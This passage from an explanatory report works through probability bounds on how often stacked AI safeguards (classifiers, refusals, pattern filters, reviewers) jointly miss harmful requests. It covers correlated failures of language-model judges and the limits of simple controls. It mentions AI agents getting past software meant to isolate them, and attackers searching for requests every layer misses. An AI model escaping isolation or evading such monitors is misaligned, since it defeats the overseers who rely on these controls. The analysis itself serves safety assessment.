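The second factor is the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could ever matter, rather than a failure rate. The two factors can be multiplied because the simple channel is either perfect or imperfect before any request arrives, so a hard request can't change which it is. For an imperfect simple channel, the calculation uses the worst case, in which it fails whenever the complex one does.

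Suppose an AI product's classifiers and refusals together miss at most 5% of harmful requests, and a simple second control has a 5% chance of being imperfect. The probability that a harmful request gets past all of these safeguards is then at most 0.25%, without any assumption about which requests are hard.

The two probabilities are themselves uncertain, and a single doubt may affect both, such as whether the developers misunderstood what the product has to prevent. Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability to such a shared doubt and assume that the system always fails if the doubt is justified. If that probability is 1%, the limit in the example rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0125.

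None of the four safeguards in the running example qualifies as the simple channel, because tests have shown that each misses some requests. Each one's probability of being imperfect is therefore 1. Multiplying the other channel's miss rate by 1 leaves it unchanged, which gives the Fréchet bound again.

Bloomfield and Rushby say in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that conventional software can check some results that only AI can produce, but systems built mostly around a language model will probably need more AI to check them. They also point out that correct behaviour is hard to specify for a general assistant, and a control can't be perfect if its task can't be defined.

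Simple controls are more plausible where the harm is a specific action. Srivastava's example is a check on a company's server that rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model writes. A developer could inspect every line of it. Withholding the password that an agent would need to delete a database is simpler still. The filter that blocked a known secret in 15,000 attacks is another example, because the developer knew exactly what text it had to look for.

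Simple code isn't enough, though. Yang's rules are ordinary text patterns, and they missed about half of the harmful actions in the collection they weren't written for. A smaller set of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions across all three collections. Both programs may work exactly as written and still miss much of the harm. An isolation rule such as "no agent may contact another" is easy to state, but the software that enforces it can be complicated, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got past the software meant to isolate them. No simple check for attack code seems likely soon.

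### Confidence that the layers are no worse than independent

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo published a different argument in 2013, which doesn't need a perfect channel. An assessor states how confident they are that two channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. For the rest of the probability, the assessor assumes the worst dependence possible. With confidence c, the conservative estimate is

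c × (product of the failure rates) + (1 − c) × (smallest failure rate).

The same reasoning works for four layers. With 90% confidence in independence, the running example gives 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.0050, a hundred times the independent figure. Raising the confidence to 99% gives 0.00055. Nearly all of the estimate comes from the remaining doubt about independence, so the estimate falls roughly in proportion to that doubt.

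Littlewood and Povyakalo also show how to revise the estimate after tests without a joint failure. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence and then sees no joint miss in 560 harmful requests, the estimate for the running example drops to about 0.00012, even when the other 10% is placed on whichever joint miss rate gives the worst result. Without the assessor's opinion, the same test only supports a limit of 0.0053. Most of the difference therefore comes from the opinion, and a sceptical reader can reasonably ask what the 90% is based on.

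High confidence in independence would be hard to defend for two language models. Every pair of judges in Yang's study missed more actions together than independent judges would, so the confidence should be close to zero and the estimate close to the upper bound. High confidence is easier to defend for written rules paired with a judge, though Yang's tests couldn't establish that those pairs were independent.

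### Whether the upper bound is useful

A developer could reasonably object that adding a safeguard may not lower the upper bound. In the running example, the bound stays at 0.05 after a company hires reviewers, even though they catch 80% of the harmful requests they see in general. If the bound were the only accepted evidence, the company would have little reason to pay for them. The bound is also a poor forecast. In Yang's study it allowed 55 joint misses, and there were 2. An analyst who wants to compare two designs, or decide which shared cause to fix, will learn more from a beta factor or a named cause.

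Someone making a safety claim, by contrast, has to defend it against people who doubt it. Doubters can dispute the beta factor of 0.1 or the assessor's 90%, but they can dispute the upper bound only by questioning the miss rates or the test conditions. Srivastava accordingly tells analysts to use the Fréchet bounds unless they have demonstrated independence. If the product would be acceptable even at the upper bound, nobody has to settle the argument about dependence.

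The table shows how far the limit falls for the running example as the analyst adds assumptions or evidence. In the tests it includes, the three automated layers checked the same 560 harmful requests, and no request got past all three.

| Assumption or evidence | Upper limit on the stack's miss probability |
|---|---|
| Separate miss rates only | 0.05 |
| The reviewer's misses are independent of the automated layers' | 0.01 |
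| The joint test, with nothing assumed about the reviewer | 0.0053 (95% confidence) |
| The joint test and an independent reviewer | 0.0011 (95% confidence) |
| All four layers independent | 0.00005 |

If the company could accept a miss probability of 0.01, separate tests would not be enough to show that it met this target. It could argue that its reviewers are independent, but that argument would fail if they consult an assistant built on the same base model. It could also run 560 varied requests through the three automated layers together. If no request got past all three, the company would meet the target even if the reviewers approved everything. This test would cover ordinary harmful requests but not an attacker who searches for requests that all three layers miss.
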